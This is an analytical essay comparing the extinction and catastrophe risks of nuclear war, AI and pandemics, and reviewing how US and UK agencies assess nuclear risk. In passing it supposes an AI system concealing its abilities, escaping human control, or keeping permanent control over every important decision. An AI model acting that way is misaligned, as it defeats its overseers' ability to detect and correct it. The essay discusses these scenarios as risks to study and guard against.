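The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. AI ranks higher for extinction mainly because they thought an AI catastrophe would be more likely to kill everyone. Dividing each extinction forecast by the corresponding catastrophe forecast puts that chance at roughly 18 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear weapons.

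The superforecasters also reversed Ord's ranking of engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.01 per cent chance of causing extinction, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear weapons. The specialists' figures point the other way. Biological specialists gave a 1.01 per cent chance of extinction from biological causes, nearly twice the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear weapons. This doesn't fit Williams's statement that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below AI and nuclear war. Only seven biological specialists answered, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

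Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every risk. Their estimates were twice as high for nuclear catastrophe and seven times as high for nuclear extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. In percentage points, the gap between them was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

There are several reasons to doubt the specialists' estimates. The institute recruited some of the specialists through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been interested in such risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which looks more like a general disposition than separate knowledge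 of each danger.

The superforecasters' numbers have problems too. Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower forecasts, but this may be weak evidence that the lower forecasts are right. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

Very low probabilities are also hard to elicit from anyone. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that in a parallel survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee guessed that the tournament's participants would be less affected by the answer format. Still, the wording of a question may partly determine whether a forecaster says 0.4 or 0.04 per cent.

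### Newer forecasts about AI

The tournament's AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because participants made them before ChatGPT came out and badly underestimated the progress that followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the predictions that have come due. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and AI specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

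Across all the questions resolved so far, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the specialists were not necessarily right about extinction as well. The superforecasters' own answers are a better reason to revise their AI figure upwards. Those who took part in a survey after the tournament gave AI a 0.225 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but 1 per cent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. For anyone who now thinks such AI is likely well before 2070, the higher figure is closer to the superforecasters' view.

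In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel about AI catastrophes at the same threshold of 10 per cent of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the second scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, including AI, was 15 per cent.

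The 2022 participants put the risk from nuclear weapons at 4 to 8 per cent, so AI ranks below nuclear war in the slow scenario and above it in the fast one. This comparison is loose because the people and the years differ. Even the figure for the fast scenario is slightly lower than the 12 per cent that AI specialists gave in 2022 with no assumption about the speed of progress. Forecasts of catastrophe have therefore not clearly risen after four years of unexpectedly fast progress, though the 2022 group probably contained more people who already worried about extinction.

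People still disagree widely about the risk from AI. In a follow-up study by the institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither group changed its estimate much. Public figures differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes an estimate of 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

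Some alarming estimates of AI risk concern much smaller disasters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). But the MIT study's threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, while the tournament's was about 800 million deaths. A single warhead on a large city would probably meet the MIT threshold, so these percentages can't be compared with a forecast of nuclear famine.

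### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission of 35 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* identified 17 threats to human health, from nuclear conflict to obesity, smoking and low educational attainment. Lay (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity*, reports that only two carried a risk of extinction this century: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The commission thought both unlikely.

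Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one and added up the difference from 2025 to 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. The total is the health that policy could still save. Every threat on the list exceeds one billion DALYs. COVID-19 caused about half a billion, and obesity comes to 23 billion, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026).

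The illustrative nuclear figures above, a million expected deaths a year for 75 years at 40 healthy years lost per death, come to three billion DALYs. That would easily put nuclear war on the list, but with about an eighth of obesity's total. The calculation is sound for the harms it counts, since obesity harms huge numbers of people every year and nuclear war probably won't happen this year. But DALYs leave out people who would never be born and the loss of the states and hospitals that care for everyone else. The commission partly corrected for this by putting threats that could cause extinction in a separate top tier, regardless of their DALYs.

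The commission adds less new evidence about probability. Its odds of extinction from AI, 0.4 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from specialists, come from the 2022 tournament, as Anderson points out. Citing the commission and the tournament as independent support therefore counts the same forecasts twice. The odds also cover extinction from AI by any route, including systems that escape human control, whereas the commission's category is malicious use.

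The commission's categories also complicate the comparison with pandemics. Naturally occurring pandemics are among the 15 threats below the top tier, while biological weapons made with AI come under malicious AI use, so an engineered pandemic can count as an AI risk. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely before 2100. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, it also left out "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), which it considered too early to include. The commissioners plan to review the list every year.

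### The case for giving nuclear war equal priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not rank the three risks. They used nuclear war and pandemics as benchmarks, on the assumption that everyone already took those dangers seriously.

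One argument for keeping nuclear war at that level is that the weapons already exist. About 2,100 warheads are on high alert, and leaders could use them without any scientific advance. Extinction through loss of control over AI would require systems more dangerous than today's. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause such a loss of control.

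The tournament's forecasts for the years up to 2030 support this argument. Superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe at 0.5 per cent and AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, a fiftyfold difference that shrinks to twofold by 2100. Specialists put them at 1 per cent and 0.35 per cent respectively. The AI forecasts need updating, but the median expert in the 2026 survey put the risk by 2030 at only 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. A government that cares mostly about the next few years therefore has good reason to rank nuclear war at least level with AI.

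Nuclear war could also be very sudden. A crisis might last weeks, but intercontinental missiles arrive in about half an hour, and after a large exchange there would be no chance to tighten the rules. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller AI disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. Such warnings might not come, since an AI system might conceal its abilities or a pathogen might spread before anyone noticed it. Still, it's hard to think of a smaller nuclear disaster that would serve as a warning, other than a war that stopped after a few cities were destroyed.

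Shulman and Thornley argue that none of this depends on a claim about extinction. Many advocates of work on existential risk appeal to longtermism, the view that what happens to future generations matters enormously. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to that view but see two problems with basing public policy on it. First, many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Second, the argument would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk.

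They start instead from the deaths of living people. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion, and combine Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 per cent over a century

That is 1.85 per cent a decade if spread evenly. An American's chance of dying this way over the next decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

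The same method can be applied to nuclear war alone. A 5 per cent chance of war over a century is about 0.5 per cent a decade. If the war killed five of every nine people, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 0.28 per cent a decade, nearly three times the risk from cars. For 340 million Americans, that is almost a million expected deaths. A programme that cut the risk by one hundredth would prevent nearly 10,000 of them. At $10 million per death prevented, somewhat less than US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the programme would be worth nearly $100 billion over the decade, or nearly $10 billion if the risk were ten times lower.

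Nuclear war's share of the total depends on Ord's 5 per cent estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley put the chance at around 3 per cent and consider it reckless to assume less than 1 per cent this century. They also assume that every full-scale war would kill five billion people, which requires a severe nuclear winter. Shulman thinks such a winter is less likely than some published estimates imply, but still expects deaths in the billions on average.

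The cost-benefit argument supports action on nuclear war but does not show that it deserves exactly as much as AI or pandemics. A government applying the method would fund the measures that prevented the most deaths per dollar, and some of the best might be cheap measures against a smaller risk. The method is hard to apply because nobody can observe whether a nuclear policy has cut the risk by one hundredth, and this problem is at least as bad for AI.

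### The case for ranking AI and pandemics higher

The main argument for giving AI more attention than nuclear war is that nearly everyone who compares the two thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction. Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe is a hundred times as high for AI as for nuclear war, while the superforecasters and the specialists both put the risk of extinction five times as high. If future generations matter nearly as much as living people, AI's fivefold higher risk of extinction outweighs nuclear war's twofold higher risk of catastrophe.

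A plausible reason for the gap is that an AI system trying to eliminate people could keep acting against survivors, while soot and fallout could not. A nuclear war would probably leave some countries able to feed themselves. Tournament participants who gave low figures replied that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. That reply has some force against extinction but less against permanent loss of control, since an AI could leave remote villages alone and still make every important decision.

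Estimates for pandemics are more divided. Shulman and Thornley use Metaculus forecasts to derive a 7.6 per cent chance of an engineered pathogen cutting the world's population by a tenth before 2100, nearly ten times the superforecasters' figure of 0.8 per cent. Those who worry most point to the number of people who could cause such a disaster. Making a nuclear bomb in practice requires a state, because it takes enriched uranium or plutonium, while making a pathogen takes a laboratory and skill, which are both becoming easier to obtain. Deterrence also works poorly against someone who can release a virus anonymously or doesn't mind dying.

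Sceptics in the tournament asked why anyone would want such a weapon. A virus can't be aimed, might kill the attacker's own people, and has no record of winning wars. These are good reasons to expect few states to use one deliberately, but they don't apply to laboratory accidents or to groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to cause mass deaths with biological agents.

Another advantage of work on pandemics is that much of it, including vaccines, masks and disease monitoring, would also help against natural outbreaks. A government would therefore see some return on its money fairly soon, even if nobody ever released an engineered pathogen. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counts four pandemics that began in the past century and killed the equivalent of about a million people a year, adjusted for today's population. At that rate, the chance of another starting within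 a decade is about one in three.

The case for acting early is stronger when a technology changes fast. Missiles and bombers change over decades, and governments have had 80 years to learn how they fail. In the 2022 forecasts, even people who study AI misjudged what systems would do three years later. If companies will soon settle on designs and habits that are hard to reverse, safety work may achieve more now than later. Governments can't postpone nuclear safety either, but the chance to influence how nuclear technology first developed passed long ago.

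AI and pandemics also have fewer established institutions to manage them than nuclear weapons do. Even after New START expired, nuclear weapons still have inspectors, hotlines, a treaty against their spread, and professional staffs who work on little else. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system. No comparable treaty governs advanced AI, though governments have begun to act. In June 2026, the United States ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

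The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide money, and their answers help explain how someone can worry more about nuclear catastrophe and still want the next dollar to go to AI. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 added to existing efforts. The institute also asked them to allocate $50 billion in a world with no spending on any of these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk, with AI second. They apparently thought nuclear war deserved the largest total budget but was already closer to receiving what it needed. That judgement dates from 2022 and depends on what nuclear budgets actually buy.

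### AI as a cause of nuclear war

All these rankings treat the dangers as separate, but AI could make nuclear war more or less likely. For example, armed forces could use AI in early warning, to sort through satellite and radar data and judge more quickly whether a missile launch is real. In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, if leaders have eight minutes to decide and an alarm takes four minutes on average to resolve, there is a 14 per cent chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out. If AI cut that average to two minutes, the chance would fall to 2 per cent.

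But the other side can use AI too. If faster planning and faster weapons left leaders only four minutes, the chance would return to 14 per cent. Developers would also have to train AI warning systems on simulations, because they have no data from a real nuclear attack, and systems trained that way can fail on unusual inputs. Petrov had reasons to distrust his satellites in 1983. An officer may find it harder to distrust software that reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence after years of being right about everything else.

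AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war less obviously, through decision support. Many people are reassured by the rule that a human must authorise any nuclear launch. Even with that rule in place, AI could filter the reports a president sees, estimate what the enemy intends, or list the options in an order that makes one look natural. A leader with six minutes to decide can't check any of this. If several agencies used similar models, they might all make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

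Cyber operations add another danger because a state that finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its missiles. AI that finds software flaws quickly would allow more such intrusions, including by groups that want two other countries to fight. During a crisis, a government that feared losing control of its forces might use them early, or give local commanders permission to fire. AI could also help defenders find and repair the flaws first, so its overall effect is unclear.

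AI might also weaken confidence in retaliation. Shulman and Thornley mention the view that most nuclear risk comes from future technology that casts doubt on a country's ability to strike back, because this doubt creates a reason to strike first. One example would be AI that could find submarines or mobile launchers in huge amounts of sensor data. Even if it worked poorly, Chinese or Russian leaders who believed the United States could find most of their launchers might put more warheads on alert, which would raise the risk of an accident.

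Nobody has a good estimate of how much these effects add or subtract. Participants in the 2022 tournament listed the effect of advanced AI among the main uncertainties in their nuclear forecasts, and some named nuclear weapons as a way an AI system might kill large numbers of people. In the 2026 survey, military systems that use AI ranked behind infrastructure failures and cyberattacks among the expected causes of a serious AI accident. The experts who attributed the largest share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought that catastrophes without AI were still a substantial risk.

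If a false alarm from an AI system led to a war that killed two billion people, an assessor could record the deaths under AI or under nuclear war. If separate departments kept separate lists, the war might appear on both, or on neither if each department assumed the other was responsible. A measure that reduced both risks might also lose funding if it were listed under the lower-ranked one. Two such measures are keeping AI-generated warnings separate from independent sensors and giving leaders more time to decide. More time would help whether the false alarm came from a language model or, as in 1995, from a Norwegian research rocket.

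## How the United States government assesses the risk

The United States government has estimated the damage from a nuclear war since the 1950s, but it has published very little about how likely one is. From the mid-1950s to 1965, a secret panel, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, briefed presidents on what an all-out war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. "Net" meant that the panel considered both sides' plans together. For example, American attacks on Soviet airfields would reduce the number of bombs that reached American cities. After a briefing in January 1956, President Eisenhower wrote in his diary that about 65 per cent of Americans would need medical care, and that most of them would have no chance of getting it. The panel did not estimate the probability of war, and it could not consider nuclear winter, which nobody had yet modelled.

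Pentagon analysts made similar calculations to decide how many weapons were enough. In the mid-1960s, Alain Enthoven calculated that a 400-megaton retaliation would kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry (cited in Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024). Such figures helped planners judge whether the threat of retaliation was severe enough to deter an attack. The figures left out deaths in countries that took no part in the war.

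In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, released a public study of four kinds of attack, from a strike on a single city such as Detroit or Leningrad to a huge attack on military and economic targets. For the largest, it reported government estimates of up to 165 million American deaths. The office warned that the effects nobody could calculate, such as economic collapse, were "at least as important as those for which calculations are attempted". But this study too gave no probability of war, and it left out nuclear winter.

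### The 2022 Act

Congress asked for a much broader assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A permanent collapse with survivors would therefore count only as a global catastrophe.

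The Act gives six examples of threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment. They must work with senior officials from 16 other departments and offices, including the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads.

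The list doesn't name the Department of Agriculture or the Director of National Intelligence, though Homeland Security may add others. Both omissions are odd for nuclear war, because most of the deaths in the worst estimates come from hunger, and the likelihood of war depends heavily on what foreign leaders intend.

An earlier Senate bill would have given the work to an interagency committee. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would also have reported on whether the government's plans to keep itself running were adequate for each risk. The final Act does not include this committee.

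The assessment must include:

- expert estimates of total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, in words and numbers
- an account of what limits the assessment, and proposals for better ones

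The qualification about feasibility applies to the individual threats but not to the total, which is strange because estimating the total requires some view of its parts.

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years. A 30-year horizon suits supervolcanoes, whose risk barely changes, but nuclear risk can change within weeks and has changed a great deal in the past decade.

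The Act also requires Homeland Security and FEMA to add an annex to each of the main plans for how federal agencies respond to disasters together. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, including when "multiple levels of critical infrastructure" are destroyed or out of action for a long time. The strategy must cover public alerts during periods of high threat, supplies of essential goods and agreements with allies. The department must then lead a national exercise to test the strategy and revise it based on the results.

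These duties fit a nuclear attack on the United States well but a foreign nuclear war less well, because the provision on basic needs refers to catastrophic incidents "in the United States". If soot from a war between India and Pakistan ruined American harvests, planners could treat the food shortage as the incident, but the Act doesn't clearly require them to prepare for such a shortage.

### The RAND assessment

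Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its release to about the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The assessment includes a notice that its results don't necessarily reflect the department's policy.

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on all six threats. They took "emerging technologies" to mean mainly AI and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Their main statements about likelihood and evidence vary greatly in precision:

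| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable, but better studied than for many other threats |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
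| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects |
| Asteroids about 3 km wide | One every 10 million years or so | Geological record and observation of the sky |

The most exact estimates are for natural hazards, which are among the least likely to strike soon. A supereruption has about a 0.2 per cent chance of happening in the next 30 years, and an impact by a 3-kilometre asteroid about 1 in 330,000. The range for nuclear war covers nearly every possible probability, so it is of little use to an official comparing the risks.

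The highest forecast in the chapter's table is 54 per cent by 2100, well below 80 per cent. It is equivalent to Martin Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year. Hellman's own range was 0.3 to 3 per cent a year, or roughly 20 to 90 per cent by 2100, so the upper end may explain the headline.

The table also misstates Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. It lists 0.01 per cent, but his book gives 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Anyone using the official assessment to compare Ord's figures across threats would therefore understate his estimate for nuclear war by a factor of ten.

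The assessment is more definite about consequences. It estimates that a large war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and possibly billions indirectly, and destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars of economic value. It concludes that war will probably become both more likely and potentially more destructive over the next decade, because of growing arsenals, worse relations between the nuclear powers and weaker arms control. New START expired in 2026 without a replacement, as the assessment had warned might happen.

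### What it says about extinction

The assessment's summary says that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war "could result in human extinction", but its nuclear chapter concludes that existing or foreseeable arsenals are unlikely to cause extinction unless someone designs and uses the weapons for that purpose. An official who read only the summary would miss this condition.

Willis and colleagues support their conclusion with a calculation about soot. They assume that 50 weapons of 15 kilotons strike each of the 31 cities that had at least 10 million people in 2016. On worst-case assumptions, each city would produce up to 5.22 Tg of soot, or about 162 Tg in all. The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs put between 750 and 2,500 Tg into the stratosphere. If only 6 per cent of the soot from the cities rose that high, as in the Los Alamos simulations, less than 10 Tg would reach the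 stratosphere.

The gap is reassuring, but 750 Tg isn't a known threshold for human extinction. The many species that the impact wiped out had no farms, fuel or stored food. Humans might survive the same conditions, or die out in milder ones. According to the analysis, strikes on every city with more than a million people could also reach that amount if every worst-case assumption held, though it describes this as implausible.

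The example of fallout makes the role of deliberate design clearer. In 1976, the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a surface explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Covering all the Earth's land would take about 60,000 such weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union could have built. World stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads, but most had yields far below a megaton.

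By the same arithmetic, fallout from the roughly 2,500 megatons in today's American and Russian arsenals could cover at most about 4 per cent of the world's land. The actual share would be smaller, because part of the yield comes from fusion and many weapons would explode in the air. Extinction by fallout would therefore require a much larger arsenal, or a "doomsday machine" like the one the strategist Herman Kahn imagined. It makes sense to plan for a terrible war with survivors and to treat any attempt to build such a machine as a separate danger.

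### Why RAND does not focus on probabilities

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not making probabilities central. They would have little confidence in any estimate because the evidence for many of these threats is thin. The threats also arise from very different processes, and comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

Instead they trace how each catastrophe would unfold and look for places to intervene. Their example is a severe solar storm, which could destroy electricity grids. People could rely less on electricity, shut the grid down when a warning came, keep spare transformers, or store food to last until engineers restored power. Each measure acts at a different stage, and a planner can see that without knowing how often such storms occur.

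This is a sensible way to find options. It also makes it easier to separate what scientists know from what they are guessing.

But the argument from thin evidence is weaker for nuclear war than for AI, and the assessment rates the nuclear evidence more highly. Its table includes forecasts close to the Act's 30-year horizon. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, nuclear specialists gave a 3.4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and superforecasters gave 0.83 per cent. The assessment could have presented that range as the best available estimate, described its weaknesses, and let officials use it.

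The assessment's key findings section also does not give the total risk over 30 years that the Act asks for. Adding the six risks would have been crude, since some could cause or worsen others. Still, Congress asked for expert estimates, which could have included a wide range and dissenting views.

### What an official could decide from it

The assessment is most useful for choosing measures that would help in several catastrophes. It recommends a portfolio that favours them because they cost less overall and offer some protection against surprises. Stored food, for example, could help after a nuclear war, a supereruption or a large asteroid impact. An official could reasonably start a small food reserve on that basis.

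Deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of the risk's probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a larger reserve would cost $2 billion a year and save a million Americans in a nuclear winter. At $10 million per life, the reserve would be worth its cost if the chance of such a winter were above 1 in 5,000 a year. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2050, the superforecasters' forecast of a nuclear catastrophe in the assessment's table works out to about 1 in 3,400 a year, and the specialists' to about 1 in 820. To justify the reserve, at least about two-thirds of such catastrophes would have to involve a severe winter under the superforecasters' forecast, or about one in six under the specialists'.

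Some of the listed measures could also make matters worse, including missile defences and "counterforce", which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Both might save lives in a war, but critics fear that preparing for counterforce makes war more likely by tempting the enemy to fire first. If a measure cut deaths in a war by a fifth but raised the annual chance of war from 1 to 1.3 per cent, expected deaths would rise by 4 per cent. The assessment describes this dispute fairly without settling it.

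The assessment offers little guidance on how much to prepare for a large nuclear war. Willis and colleagues advise governments to make plans where the evidence is adequate, as for asteroids, eruptions and pandemics, and to use more flexible methods where uncertainty can't be resolved, as for AI, extreme climate change and intentional pandemics. They give global nuclear war as an example only when they advise expanding international cooperation. A FEMA planner could still use the assessment to justify preparing for a limited attack, since Willis and colleagues say evacuation and civil defence would help in that case.

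More research could narrow the uncertainty about soot and famine, and the assessment recommends a larger federal research programme on all six threats. To learn how American policy changes the chance of war, officials would also need an analysis that includes their own government's behaviour.

### The National Academies' review of risk methods

Congress had already asked, in a 2019 law, for a review of how the government analyses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The Defense Department paid for the review, which had two phases. The first produced the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which drew on unclassified information to examine the available methods. For the second, the Academies' committee questioned officials and held meetings at the Pentagon, US Strategic Command (which is responsible for American nuclear forces)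 and other nuclear agencies.

Part of the second report remains restricted. The National Academies released a short public version in 2023 and a longer one in 2024, which restored some of the withheld text. According to the 2024 version, the full report contains "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts even though it isn't formally secret. However, the National Academies' catalogue page refers to a final classified report. Even the 2024 version is labeled "abbreviated", so outsiders can't tell how much is missing.

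In the public text, the committee says it found many analyses of narrow questions, such as a particular threat, weakness or budget choice, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. When officials make nuclear policy, they commonly rely on leaders' judgement informed by intelligence, and they often consider only the worst case or the most likely one. These methods work quickly in a crisis, but a small group of leaders can share the same bias, and considering only those two cases will not reveal an unlikely path to disaster that nobody has thought of.

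American intelligence agencies assess foreign threats, but long-standing oversight rules keep them from analysing how those threats interact with American plans. In government terms, they study "red" (the adversary) but not "blue" (the United States). According to the National Academies, analysing how deterrence might fail requires studying both.

The 2022 intelligence estimate on Russian nuclear use shows why. Take again an invented 20 per cent chance that Ukrainian forces, with American help, would encircle Russian troops, and add a 10 per cent chance that the United States would answer a Russian nuclear strike with one of its own. The chance of a nuclear exchange by that route would have been:

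0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

The intelligence agencies estimated only the middle number. American choices affected the other two and could have changed the result just as much. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had combined both sides' plans in its damage estimates, but the government abolished the subcommittee in 1965.

The US government has partial analyses of nuclear risk, and its numerical modeling is more thorough for a terrorist bomb, which might destroy one city, than for a war that could destroy hundreds. The Department of Homeland Security has a quantitative model of nuclear terrorism that generates millions of scenarios. For nuclear war, Strategic Command has a qualitative method for assessing how deterrence could fail. This method draws on other agencies for matters such as economic sanctions but concentrates on military objectives.

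Officials inside and outside the Defense Department told the committee that someone other than the department should also analyse the risk of nuclear war. The National Academies list agencies that could contribute, including the Department of Agriculture on food, the Treasury on the economy, the Federal Reserve on banking and the Department of Transportation on supply chains. This list matches the consequences of a nuclear war much better than the one in the 2022 Act.

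The committee proposes a permanent group that draws on all these agencies and outside experts, with the president's National Security Advisor coordinating it. The group would identify ways nuclear weapons could be used, estimate the consequences, use the results to set priorities, and train officials to work together in a crisis. It could begin with the temporary "tiger teams" that the White House used during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the committee thinks that to last, it would eventually need an executive order or something similar. Other suggestions include a regular workshop where agencies share their methods, and a senior intelligence officer responsible for warnings.

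Several officials also told the committee that senior leaders rarely take part in exercises involving nuclear weapons. The National Academies conclude that this makes confusion more likely in a real crisis, when a president may have only minutes to decide and no time to learn the procedure.

The proposed group would fill a gap, but under the National Security Advisor its analysts would work for the White House and might find it hard to report that the president's own policy is raising the risk. An independent group might lack access to the war plans it would need to study both sides.

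The two reviews are not wholly independent, because Henry Willis led the RAND assessment and also sat on the National Academies committee. Both recommend exploring a wide set of scenarios, and neither makes its own estimate of the likelihood of nuclear war. The RAND team covered global famine but used only public research. The National Academies committee had access to officials, but it studied their methods rather than the number of people who might die.

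### FEMA and the Act's later duties

The annexes and the national exercise were still due after the 2024 assessment. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*, a summary of the law updated in May 2026, treats the law's provisions as current. However, as of December 2026, there appears to be no public record that FEMA has completed the annexes or held the exercise.

FEMA may have done work that isn't public, since the government often keeps wartime plans confidential. A full exercise would be harder to hide, because the strategy requires cooperation with states, tribal governments, companies and charities, and a realistic test would involve many of them. The provision ordering the annexes sets no deadline, so Congress can't point to a missed one, as it could with the assessment.

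In January 2025 President Trump created a council to review FEMA, and in March he ordered state and local governments to take a larger part in preparing for disasters. At least three people served as FEMA's acting head that year. The US Agency for International Development, which the Act names as a partner and which had long delivered food in famines, stopped operating in July 2025.

No public evidence shows that these changes delayed the work the Act requires, but they would help explain any delay. Moving responsibility to the states may work for many floods and storms, but it is poorly suited to nuclear war because neighbouring states might all need help at once. The Act describes a catastrophic incident as one that may quickly exceed the resources of state and local governments.

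The 2024 assessment is the latest under the Act, but it predates both the end of New START and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. The next assessment isn't due until December 2033, though Homeland Security could update the 2024 one sooner, since the Act sets only a deadline for each report to reach Congress.

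## How Britain, other states and the United Nations assess the risk

The British government scores each major risk for likelihood and impact, which the American assessment avoided doing, and it publishes many of the scores. The public scores for nuclear war cover only a limited conflict between other countries. The government also assesses a nuclear attack on Britain but keeps the result secret. Some other states have done more to prepare for the consequences of a nuclear war than to estimate its probability. A United Nations panel is studying how such a war would affect the whole world.

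### How the British system works

The National Security Risk Assessment is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its public version is a risk register, which scores risks for likelihood and impact. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

Each risk has an owner, the department that deals with the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the owner estimates the risk's likelihood and impact, and panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the estimates.

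The owner scores a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, the 2026 scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, or within five years for other risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period is shorter for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly.

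| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

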